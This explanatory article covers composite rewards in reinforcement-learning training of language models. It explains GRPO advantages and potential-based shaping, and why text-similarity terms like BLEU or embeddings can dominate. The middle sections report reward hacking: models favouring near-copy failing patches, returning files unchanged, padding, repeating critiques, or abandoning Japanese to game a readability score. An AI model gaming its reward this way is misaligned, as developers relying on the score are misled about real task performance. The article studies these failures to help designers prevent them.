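# Composite rewards dominated by one term, such as text similarity: limiting it with caps and corroborating signals

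## What a composite reward is and how a model learns from it

A composite reward is a single training score that combines several separate scores, called reward terms, usually as a weighted sum. Developers use composite rewards in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a language model produces answers, a program or a second model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In a coding task, one term might measure whether the program passes its tests and another how closely it resembles a known solution. A term dominates when it accounts for most of the differences in reward that the model learns from. The model then learns to score higher on that term and may get worse at the task.

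Reinforcement learning comes late in a model's training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and to follow instructions by imitating worked examples. Imitation needs a correct text to copy, but Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that many practical tasks offer only a delayed verdict on a whole answer, such as a pass or a fail from a test suite. Reinforcement learning can use that verdict to train the model without a correct text.

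### From a score to a change in the model

A training round starts with a prompt. The model writes several answers to it, and because it picks each token (a word or a piece of a word) partly at random, the answers differ. A scoring program gives every answer a reward. The algorithm then works out each answer's advantage, which is how much better or worse that answer scored than its comparison group. A positive advantage makes the tokens of the answer more probable and a negative one makes them less probable. The further the advantage lies from zero, the bigger the change. In symbols, the update follows the average over sampled answers of

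advantage(y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y | x) the probability that the model gives to that answer, and ∇ the direction in which to move the model's parameters to raise that probability fastest.

The model learns only from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the standard result that subtracting an amount that depends only on the prompt from the reward doesn't change the expected update. If all the answers to a prompt score 0.9, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. A reward term also cancels out if every answer to the prompt scores the same on it, however large its weight.

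One widely used method is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced in a report on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The older standard, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains a second model of similar size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO saves that cost by letting the answers to one prompt serve as each other's yardstick. It samples a group of outputs with rewards R₁, R₂ and so on, and sets

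advantageᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean of the rewards in the group and σ their standard deviation. This step is group normalisation. When the reward arrives only at the end of an output, every token in that output gets the same advantage, the good tokens along with the bad. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64.

GRPO also limits how fast and how far the model moves. It removes the incentive to change a token's probability by a large amount in a single round, and it penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. Both limits work the same way whether or not the reward measures the right thing.

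Dividing by σ gives larger advantages to prompts on which the rewards barely vary, as Lambert describes. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out. The order of the outputs within a group and the sign of each advantage are the same either way.

### What goes into the sum

With terms r₁ to rₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the usual composite reward is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

An outcome term measures whether the output does the task, for example whether the tests pass or the final answer is correct. A shaping term guides learning toward the outcome and is not a goal in itself. Yang and colleagues list length, format, style and readability among the properties that developers encourage with shaping terms. They note that developers mostly use fixed weights, although reinforcement learning has more careful methods for combining several objectives.

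Designers add shaping terms because outcome terms often give no signal. If the reward depends only on tests and every output in a group fails them, all the rewards and advantages are zero, and the computation used to produce the group is wasted. A shaping term still ranks the failed outputs, so the model gets some direction.

Program repair, in which a model writes a patch for faulty code, has this problem. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, names sparse pass-or-fail feedback as the main difficulty. It recommends running the tests as the primary reward wherever a patch is testable, and using similarity to a reference for security vulnerabilities, where reliable tests are often missing. Systems in use mix the two freely. *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025) describes one system whose reward combines unit-test outcomes, semantic similarity and a bonus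 for removing unsafe code patterns, and another that rewards only patch similarity, to avoid the overhead of running code. *BoostAPR* (2026) takes a weighted sum of the share of tests passed and a score for whether the patch applies to the code at all, then subtracts a limited penalty for large edits. It trains reward models to predict the result, and these guide the repair model.

Each of these terms is a proxy for whether the bug is fixed, and a model can raise a proxy's score without fixing the bug. Reward hacking means gaining reward in ways that do not serve the task the reward was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), another survey, traces it to Goodhart's law, which says that an imperfect measure becomes unreliable under strong pressure to optimise it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) separates reward hacking from the broader idea of specification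 gaming, in which a system satisfies an objective as written but not its purpose, and uses "reward hacking" only for exploits of the reward or measurement itself.

In the standard example, an agent trained on a boat-racing game was rewarded for collecting items as well as for winning. It ended up circling a small area to collect the same items again and again, and never finished the race. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because the update rule strengthens whatever behavior scored above average. Yang and colleagues conclude that each added shaping term creates another way to exploit the reward, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer degrees of freedom.

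### Four patches for one bug

Take a model that must repair a bug, with the reward

R = 0.4 T + 0.6 S

T is 1 if the patch passes the tests and 0 if it fails. S is a text similarity score between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the patch matches a reference patch, the fix that a programmer made. The comparison can use characters, words or embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content). The model samples four patches without access to the reference.

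| Patch | T | S | Reward R | Advantage | Advantage with tests alone as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 1.73 |
| B | 0 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.96 | −0.58 |
| C | 0 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.18 | −0.58 |
| D | 0 | 0.45 | 0.27 | −1.66 | −0.58 |

The four rewards have a mean of 0.46 and a standard deviation of about 0.114. Patch A fixes the bug in its own way, so it looks little like the reference. Patch B copies the reference almost word for word, but a small difference leaves the bug in place, perhaps a "less than" where the programmer wrote "less than or equal". B gets the largest advantage of the group, nearly twice A's. C also fails but still gets a small positive advantage. The update discourages only D, which scores lowest because it neither passes nor resembles the reference closely enough.

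Passing the tests adds 0.4 to A's reward, but B's similarity is 0.75 higher than A's, which adds 0.45 at a weight of 0.6. Under these weights, a failing patch outranks a passing one whenever its similarity is higher by more than 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds. C's similarity is only 0.60 higher than A's, so C ranks below A. The division by σ in group normalisation does not cause this order. Without it, the advantages are 0.06, 0.11, 0.02 and −0.19, and B still ranks first.

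An exact copy of the reference would pass the tests and earn the highest possible composite reward, 1.0. But a model learns from the patches it can currently produce, and among these four, the patch with the highest reward is not the one that does best on the tests.

A toy calculation illustrates what repeated updates might do. Suppose the model can write only these four patches and starts with a 25% chance of each. In every round, training multiplies each patch's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the four to sum to one. The share of passing patches first rises to about 30%, because D quickly disappears and frees probability for the others. Then B crowds out A too, and the pass rate sinks toward zero. The reward would therefore look successful to someone who checked the tests only early in the run. Yang and colleagues cite a proof that true performance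 follows the same rise and fall when developers use an imperfect score to steer a finished model's answers without retraining it.

### Potential-based shaping and why it does not help here

Reinforcement learning has a theorem about which added rewards are safe, and a designer might hope that it covers S. The problem behind the theorem appears in a 1998 experiment quoted in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of course slides. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and the rider went round in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near the starting point. In the slides' simplified version, each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If every move towards the goal also earns 3 points, a forward move is worth +2 and a backward move −1, so the rider can gain 1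 point each time it goes forward and back, without end.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of added reward that avoids this. Give every state x, meaning every situation the learner can be in, a number Φ(x), its potential. For a move from x to x′, add

F(x, x′) = γΦ(x′) − Φ(x)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The theorem holds that any policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is best with F added is also best without it, and the reverse. In the bicycle example the potential rises by 3 at each stage toward the goal, so a backward move now loses the 3 points that the forward move gained, and the loop costs 2 points, just as it did before anyone added anything. Ng and colleagues also showed that the form is necessary, in the sense that any other added reward may change the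 best policy unless one assumes more about the task.

The proof rests on cancellation. Each state's potential enters once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out what is left over when an episode runs for N steps from x₀ to x_N:

shaped total = original total + γᴺΦ(x_N) − Φ(x₀)

Actions can affect where an episode ends but not where it starts, so only the final potential can change which actions are best. Grześ gives an example with two end states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. For any γ above 10/99, the shaped reward is higher for the state with no reward. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops prevents this.

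Now apply this to the patches. In the usual setup for language models, as Lambert explains, a prompt and one completion make up a whole episode, with a single reward for the completed response and no discounting. There is one step, from the prompt to the finished patch. With the final potential at zero, the added reward is

F = 0 − Φ(prompt)

which is the same number for A, B, C and D. Say Φ(prompt) is 0.3 and the tests are the only other reward. The rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 become 0.7, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3. The mean falls by 0.3 as well, and the advantages stay at 1.73 and −0.58. The shaping is perfectly safe and has no effect at all. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, makes the general point that the potential adds equally to the value of every action in a state, so it cannot alter the choice between them.

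To bring similarity back in, a designer would have to give the finished patch a nonzero potential. Setting that potential to 0.6 S, with Φ(prompt) at zero, turns a tests-only reward of 0.4 T into 0.4 T + 0.6 S. This is the original composite reward, and it requires the nonzero final potential that Grześ rules out. A similarity score on the finished answer therefore changes the objective whenever two answers to the same prompt differ in similarity, whatever the designer calls it.

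A language model chooses tokens one at a time, so a potential defined on unfinished text can reward progress along the way. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes a signal of this kind, based on predictions about length. Over a full response, however, these rewards add up to a term that depends only on the starting point. GRPO in its outcome form uses only the total reward, so they don't affect the update. An algorithm that credits tokens separately could use them to learn faster without changing the goal.

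Even there, the guarantee has conditions. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states the classical result for a potential that stays fixed over time, so the result does not cover a potential that changes along with the model. *TACO* (2026) trains tool-using agents with a difference of potentials, but presents the theorem only as an argument for the soundness of its design, because it applies the signal to whole runs under GRPO's normalisation and its potential only approximates the value of a state. The theorem gives even less support to the S in the bug-repair reward, because S scores the finished patch, where a safe potential has to be zero.

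## What a text-similarity score measures and how it is exploited

Several formulas can compute the S in the bug-repair reward. None of them involves running the code or checking facts. They count different things, so different wrong outputs score well under each.

### Matching characters

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. A common similarity score is

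similarity = 1 − distance / length of the longer text

Suppose the reference patch contains the line `if (i <= n)`, which has 11 characters. The faulty line `if (i < n)` omits the `=` and scores 1 − 1/11, or 0.91. For whole numbers, `if (i < n + 1)` is equivalent to the reference, but it is five edits away, so it scores lower than the faulty line, at 1 − 5/14, or 0.64. Numbers in prose have the same problem. For example, "retry after 90 seconds" scores 0.95 against "retry after 30 seconds".

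### Matching words

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4 it takes pₙ, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and combines the four:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty, BP, equals 1 if the output is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the reference length and c is the output length. An n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so repeating a matching word beyond that does not raise the score.

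Take the reference "the function returns zero when the list does not contain the key", and an output that leaves out "not". All 11 of its words match, as do 9 of 10 pairs, 7 of 9 triples and 5 of 8 runs of four. With a brevity penalty of 0.91, BLEU is 0.74 for a sentence that means the opposite. A second output, "the result is 0 if the key is missing from the list", is correct. It shares no run of three words with the reference, so its BLEU is zero. (Many implementations smooth the formula to avoid exact zeros.)

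ROUGE, which comes from research on summaries, measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that reappear in the output. ROUGE-1 counts single words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Researchers often combine recall with precision, the share of the output that matches, in a single F-score. METEOR matches individual words and counts shared stems and synonyms as matches. It gives recall much more weight than precision and lowers the score when the matches are scattered across many separate fragments.

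| Measure | "not" left out (wrong) | Reworded (right) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.74 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| METEOR, exact matches only | 0.92 | 0.37 |

### Comparing embeddings

Embedding models give texts with related content similar lists of numbers. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between two lists u and v:

cosine = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u as a vector. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, most without a clear meaning. As a toy example, suppose there are only three entries, which represent list lookup, return values and negation. The reference is (4, 3, 1) and the output without "not" is (4, 3, 0), so their cosine is 25 / (5.10 × 5), or 0.98. The reworded sentence would ideally also get (4, 3, 1), and so a cosine of 1. Embeddings can therefore give a correct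 answer a high score even when it is worded differently, but a missing negation lowers the score very little.

Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues (2025), in *Excision Score*, list negation, rare words and specialist jargon among the weak points of such semantic measures. They add that the scores are hard to interpret, since the gap between 0.7 and 0.8 may mean different things for different models or datasets.

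### Why designers use similarity anyway

Similarity is quick to compute because it needs no test environment. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) sorts five rewards by the resources they require and puts similarity to a reference solution in the middle tier, above simple format checks and below running the tests. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a BLEU reward made each training step 0.67% slower than a reward of random numbers, while a trained reward model made it 8.28% slower. Tests on whole software projects can take far longer. Gruzinov and colleagues cite one evaluation of about 300 such tasks that took two days, though another team finished 500 in an hour on powerful hardware.

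Tests can also check the wrong thing. *ReCode* (2025) trains models to move code from an old version of a programming library to a new one. It rejects the pass rate as a reward because the goal is migration, not general correctness. Its reward combines edit similarity to the migrated code with a syntax check.

Similarity scores are also attractive because they are almost never zero and rarely tie, so they still rank the outputs when all of them fail the tests. If a model fixes a given bug in 2% of its attempts, about 85% of its groups of eight attempts will contain no passing output. The ranking helps in those groups only if the failures closer to the reference are also closer to a working fix.

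### When doing nothing scores 0.995

Many tasks call for a small change to a long text, so the unchanged input is already very similar to the reference. For example, if a 200-line file has one wrong line, the reference replaces that line and keeps the other 199. If S is the share of lines that match the reference, a model that returns the file unchanged scores 199/200, or 0.995.

| Output | Tests | Whole-file S | S adjusted for doing nothing | Changed lines only |
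|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference fix | pass | 1.000 | 1 | 1 |
| File untouched | fail | 0.995 | 0 | 0 |
| Bug left in, another line altered | fail | 0.990 | −1 | 0 |
| Different correct fix, three lines altered | pass | 0.985 | −2 | 0 |

Whole-file similarity ranks the different correct fix last. In the composite reward 0.4 T + 0.6 S, the 0.4 for passing the tests far outweighs the 0.006 lost on similarity. But when every output in a group fails, T is the same for all of them and only similarity separates them. Suppose one output leaves the file alone, and three others try to repair the faulty line, fail, and alter two, three and four lines in total. Their similarities are 0.995, 0.990, 0.985 and 0.980. Group normalisation divides these small differences by a standard deviation of 0.0056, which gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The model therefore learns to leave the file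 alone, and reducing the weight on S doesn't prevent this, because any positive weight gives the same advantages.

Published baselines show how high the do-nothing score can be on real code. *CodeXGLUE* (2021), a collection of programming benchmarks, includes a "naive" method that submits the buggy function unchanged as its repair. On short Java functions, this copy scored 78.06 BLEU (on a scale of 0 to 100), higher than all three trained models. The best of these, CodeBERT, scored 77.42, although it produced the exact reference fix in 16.4% of cases and the copy never did. On longer functions, the copy scored 90.91 and CodeBERT scored 91.07. *Program Repair with Minimal Edits Using CodeT5* (2023) also reported a higher BLEU for the copy (90.80) than for an older trained model (88.67).

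The gap between copying the input and using a trained model is wider where edits are larger. In *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (2022), where models revise code in response to a reviewer, copying scored 58.75 and a trained model scored 77.03. Because the gap varies, designers have to measure the copying baseline on their own data, but researchers often leave it out. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025), a review of that field, found no copying baseline in any of the articles it surveyed, and concluded that their BLEU scores of 70% to 80% showed little about whether the models improved the code.

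Gruzinov and colleagues prove that the problem grows with the length of the shared text. Suppose the correct result is XZ, where X is unchanged text and Z is the required edit, and the model writes XW, where W is entirely wrong. As X gets longer, nearly all the n-grams in the output come from X, so BLEU approaches 1. They report the same limit for edit similarity, ROUGE and METEOR.

One remedy is to subtract S₀, the score for doing nothing, and rescale:

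adjusted S = (S − S₀) / (1 − S₀)

Subtracting S₀ without dividing has no effect in GRPO, because S₀ is the same for every output to a prompt. The division does affect a composite reward, and it can do harm. In the 200-line file, it multiplies every difference in S by 200, so the different correct fix would earn 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8, less than the zero for an untouched file. Setting negative values of the similarity term to zero solves this, and the correct fix earns 0.4. The four failures in the all-fail group then all score zero, so the model no longer learns to do nothing from that group, but it doesn't learn anything else from it either.

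The other remedy is to compare only the changes. The last column of the table shows the number of lines that the output and the reference changed in the same way, divided by the number that either of them changed. Excision Score, which Gruzinov and colleagues propose, makes a finer comparison. It aligns the original, the reference and the output, removes whatever all three share, and compares the n-grams in what remains. An attempt that gets part of the edit right receives partial credit, so failed attempts can still have different scores. On HumanEvalFix, a set of buggy functions with tests, the score's correlation with passing the tests was 12% higher than that of SARI, the next-best measure, and more than 21% higher than BLEU's. When the researchers added more unchanged text around the bugs, the margins grew to 20% over SARI and more than 30% over BLEU.

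Some training systems separate the edit from its surroundings. *AiXapply* (2026) trains a small model to merge a code change into a full file. Its reward counts errors line by line, with a coefficient of 0.25 for errors inside the intended edit and 0.35 for damage elsewhere. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) trains a model to write realistic bugs. It compares these bugs with real ones by embedding only the diff, the list of changes.

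A penalty on large edits brings the do-nothing problem back. *CROCODIL* (2026) computes the size of an edit as D = (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1) and uses the term

1 / (1 + α × D_model / D_developer)

If the developer changed 39 characters on one line, D_developer is 80. With α at 1, a model edit of the same size earns 0.5, while making no edit earns 0.99. A term like this is safe only when combined with another that rewards success.

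But sometimes the user wants no edit, as in 5,705 of the training examples described in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026). On such prompts S₀ is 1 and the adjusted score divides by zero, so a designer has to score them separately.

### Padding, fragments and repetition

Other exploits don't require long stretches of shared text. Early evidence comes from *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017), which compared news summarisers trained in three ways: by imitating human summaries, by reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the only reward, and by a mix of both. Five people rated each of 100 summaries per model from 1 to 10.

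| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE score produced the worst summaries. One, about a Formula 1 race, started well and then broke down into "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the imitation model's readable version scored 41.58. Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs, as the reward, and the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

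Image captioning had a similar problem with CIDEr, a measure that compares a caption with several human ones and gives rare n-grams more weight. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018) found that 46.4% of the captions from one CIDEr-trained model ended in fragments such as "with a" or "on a". A typical caption was "a tall building with a clock tower with a". These phrases are common in human captions, so an extra one probably adds another match or two. Removing the fragments lowered the model's CIDEr score from 101.8 to 96.1. They then trained a model that could only continue with word sequences common in human captions, which eliminated the fragments. In 1,000 comparisons over 200 images, volunteers preferred its captions 400 times and those of an unconstrained model 251 times, and saw no difference in the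 rest.

A caption can also contradict the reference while sharing most of its words. *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards* (2017) therefore lowers the CIDEr reward when a second model rates the reference's logical support for the caption as too low.

These models were small and weak by current standards, but much larger ones have learned the same kinds of exploit. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a language model to judge answers by writing critiques, and rewards it for matching critiques that people wrote. The first version of this reward measured recall, the fraction of the person's points that the model matched. The model wrote an excessive number of critiques, and its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. If a person made three points, a model that makes four and matches two has a recall of 0.67, and one that makes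 forty and matches all three has a recall of 1.

An F-score penalizes this, because forty points with three matches have a precision of only 0.075. But repetition can raise precision if the scorer counts every copy as a match. One match among four points gives a precision of 0.25, and writing that match 17 times beside the three misses gives 0.85. In long training runs with an F-score, the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its responses grew very long and the similarity reward kept rising, but the reward for correct judgements fell. The remedy was to have the model that computes similarity check for repeated arguments first.

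When Jiang and colleagues rewarded a model for the share of a reference's keywords that it mentioned, the model padded its answers to cover as many keywords as possible, making them very long. It averaged 17.8 over five instruction-following benchmarks, compared with 31.1 for the full version of their method.

### Similarity rewards that worked

That full version, called RLVRR, also scores keywords, but takes their order and number into account. A language model first extracts short keywords from the reference, about 15% of its text. The reward for each key point is the length of the longest keyword sequence that the output and the reference share in order, divided by the larger of the two keyword counts. Suppose the reference has "refund", "30 days" and "receipt". An output with those three keywords in the same order scores 3/3, but one that repeats each keyword three times scores 3/9. RLVRR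 averages this content score with a style score from small programs that check properties such as length and formatting. On the same benchmarks, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 28.8 when its reward came from a trained reward model and 23.8 when it came from plain BLEU.

BLEU did better in *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which first tested whether it agrees with people. On 889 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site, BLEU with five model-written references picked the answer the user preferred 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer. Agreement depended heavily on the quality of the references. With a single reference from a very small model, it dropped to 60.9%, worse than choosing by length. BLEU was also weak on mathematics, probably because equivalent expressions can look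 quite different.

They then trained three models with GRPO on 5,000 prompts, using BLEU as the only reward. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, this raised the average over four benchmarks from 34.3 to 44.6. Training with the reward model raised it to 45.9, imitating the references to 40.0, and random rewards to 35.3. BLEU scored 2.4 points below the reward model on the smaller Qwen model and slightly above it on Llama. Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. One judged the BLEU-trained model at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. Those figures include ties, so the second researcher preferred the other model in 47.5% of cases.

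There was no obvious reward hacking. The BLEU-trained 7B model opened 27.1% of its answers with "Certainly!", but fewer than 1% of the references contained the word, so BLEU can hardly have rewarded it. Training with the reward model produced "Sure!" even more often.

The two studies disagree about BLEU. Jiang and colleagues found it clearly worse than a reward model, and worse even than imitating the references, at both model sizes they tested. Their prompts, references and benchmarks differed from those of Chang and colleagues, who drew mostly on writing tasks, where they had found that BLEU agreed best with other judges. Chang and colleagues also kept only the prompts on which the starting model scored lowest. BLEU's success in their study may depend on that selection. Their result also came from a single pass over 5,000 prompts, and the critique-writing model began to repeat itself only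 late in training.

In program repair, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on Nvidia's reasoning models, trained a 14-billion-parameter model without running any tests. The reward was based on how similar the model's patch was to the human-written one, measured either by matching text or by a semantic score from Kimi-Dev-72B, a large coding model. Training generally improved repair, and the semantic score worked better than text matching. Text similarity scores below 0.5 were unreliable, and adjusting the reward to account for this improved results. The semantic score needed no such adjustment and was informative even when the patches looked different.

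### When similarity is usable

A similarity score works best when most correct answers resemble the reference. Correct answers vary little when the task is to merge a given change into a file or move code to a new library version. Using several good references helps when answers vary more. Mathematics and open-ended bug fixing are harder to score this way, because a correct answer can differ from every reference.

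Easy exploits must also score badly. A designer can check this before training by scoring the unchanged input, a copy of the prompt, a padded answer and a correct but reworded answer. If the unchanged input beats the reworded answer, as in the 200-line file, the score should cover only the changes.

The reward also needs something other than similarity to define success. *NES* (2025), a system that suggests a programmer's next edit, gives 1.0 for an exact match and half the similarity score for a near miss, so a near miss always earns less. Outputs that are not similar enough get −1. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (Kim and Seo, 2024) tested embedding similarity as one factor among several. Rewarding only similarity to the question failed to raise the score from a strong reward model that stood in for human judgement. Multiplying similarity by terms for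 length and for avoiding repetition did raise it, but that mixture cut the model's score on a set of standard language tasks from 34.9 to 22.6. The loss disappeared when questions with a definite answer got a different reward, based on similarity to a reference and without the length bonus.

The four patches from the bug-repair example show why a similarity cut-off cannot replace a measure of success. Suppose a designer acts on the warning about low text similarity by setting S to zero whenever it falls below 0.5. Patch D, which fails and has an S of 0.45, then receives no reward. But patch A, the only one that fixes the bug, has an S of 0.20, so it loses its similarity reward too. Its total drops from 0.52 to 0.40, below the 0.48 of the failing patch C, and its advantage shrinks from 0.53 to 0.17.

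## Putting the terms on a common scale

A term's influence in training depends on both its weight and how much it varies within a group of outputs. In a reward of 0.9 r₁ + 0.1 r₂, the first term has nine times the weight of the second but may matter less. Suppose the outputs all score about the same on r₁, with a standard deviation of 0.05, while r₂ has a standard deviation of 1. Multiplied by their weights, these become 0.045 and 0.1, so the second term varies more than twice as much as the first.

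### How variance decides which term steers

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how closely the advantage follows each term. Let rᵢ be a term with its weight already multiplied in, σᵢ its standard deviation, and σ the standard deviation of the total reward R. GRPO's advantage is A = (R − μ) / σ. Subtracting the mean leaves covariances unchanged, so

Cov(rᵢ, A) = Cov(rᵢ, R) / σ

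Since R is the sum of the terms, Cov(rᵢ, R) equals the term's own variance, σᵢ², plus its covariances with all the other terms, which together make Xᵢ. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of A is 1. This gives

Corr(rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ × σᵢ)

For independent terms, Xᵢ is zero and the correlation is σᵢ / σ. Two independent terms with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have variances that sum to 26, so σ is 5.10 and their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. The second term almost entirely determines the advantage. If the first term is the test result, an output's advantage depends very little on whether it passed.

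Ichihara and colleagues state the result for very large groups. The same formula applies to a group of 8 or 16 outputs, but with that group's own variances, so the correlations change from one group to the next. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by σ, gives the same correlations.

High variance may also be just noise. In one test, a model chose among 50 options, each with a true value, and three scores measured that value with random errors whose standard deviations were 10, 1 and 0.1. The second score also subtracted a tenth of the first. GRPO improved the two more precise scores slowly or not at all. An erratic AI judge could outweigh a reliable test in the same way if their scores were added together.

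### Measuring each term's influence

A designer can log two numbers per term. One is the correlation above. The other is the term's share of the within-group variance:

shareᵢ = Cov(rᵢ, R) / Var(R)

The shares add up to 1 because the variance of a sum equals the sum of all pairwise covariances. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to show how one term can dominate. In its example of four outputs and three terms, the third term has a variance of 14.17 and the total reward has a variance of 15.55, so the third term's variance alone is 91.1% of the total. Its covariances with the other two terms raise its share to 93.3%. A share can also be negative, which means outputs that score higher on that term tend to get a lower total reward.

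For the four patches and the reward 0.4 T + 0.6 S, the log would read:

| | Tests (0.4 T) | Similarity (0.6 S) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation in the group | 0.173 | 0.176 |
| Share of variance | 46% | 54% |
| Correlation with the advantage | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Neither term dominates. The only patch that passes is also the least similar to the reference, so T and S have a correlation of −0.79. Much of their variance therefore cancels, which keeps both correlations low. Yet the failing patch B still gets the highest reward. So the reward can rank outputs incorrectly even when the log doesn't show the warning sign of one term dominating.

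These numbers need averaging over many groups and tracking through the run, since a term's spread shrinks as the model masters it. The log should leave out groups in which every reward is the same, because they have no variance to divide among the terms. Keeping all-fail groups separate also helps, because similarity's share is 100% there. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) similarly recommends checking what each term contributes, not just its coefficient, and logging every term so that it is clear which one is rising when accuracy falls.

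### The translation experiment

Ichihara and colleagues trained three small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The reward added two scores. BLEURT is a trained model that compares a translation with a reference, and jReadability estimates how easy a Japanese text is to read. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, then compared the translations with those of the untrained model. Its verdicts were never part of the reward. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B:

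| Training | Readability | BLEURT | Win rate against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.65 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.90 | 0.60 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.77 | 0.63 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.66 | 68.8% |

Plain GRPO raised the readability score while the translations got worse. The model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its "translations" was a simplified version of the English sentence. It scored 0.99 for readability because the formula was built for Japanese and gave English text a high score.

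The spread of the two scores fits the explanation. On news texts, Llama's readability scores had a standard deviation of 0.205, compared with 0.064 for its BLEURT scores. Those figures measure spread across different texts, not across several translations of one text. If the same ratio held within groups and the scores were independent, the advantage would correlate at 0.95 with readability and 0.30 with BLEURT. So the reference-based score had less influence here. Whether a similarity term dominates depends on its spread relative to the other terms, so the designer has to measure their spreads.

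The damage varied by model. Plain GRPO also lowered BLEURT for the other two small models, Sarashina and Qwen, but their win rates still rose to 66.0% and 53.0%, compared with 76.8% and 88.8% under MO-GRPO. On a larger, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, plain GRPO improved readability without lowering BLEURT. All the win rates come from one AI judge, with no human evaluation.

### Normalising each term before adding

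MO-GRPO moves the normalisation. GRPO adds the terms and then normalises the total, whereas MO-GRPO normalises each term within the group and then adds:

A = (r₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + (r₂ − μ₂)/σ₂ + … + (r_K − μ_K)/σ_K

Each of the K terms now has a variance of 1. If the terms are independent, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage. In the two-term example with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations change from 0.20 and 0.98 to 0.71 each. Multiplying a term by any positive number makes no difference, so a score from 0 to 100 has the same influence as that score divided by 100.

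*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, uses the same step to address a different problem. GDPO stands for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. The paper's example has two outputs and two pass-or-fail terms, so each output has a total of 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. (The paper computes the standard deviation with n − 1 instead of n, so these are not −1 and 1.) If the totals are 0 and 2, GRPO gives the same advantages, although the better output now passes both terms. GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and 1.41 in the second. It then normalises the sums again over the whole batch, so that the updates don't grow with the number of terms.

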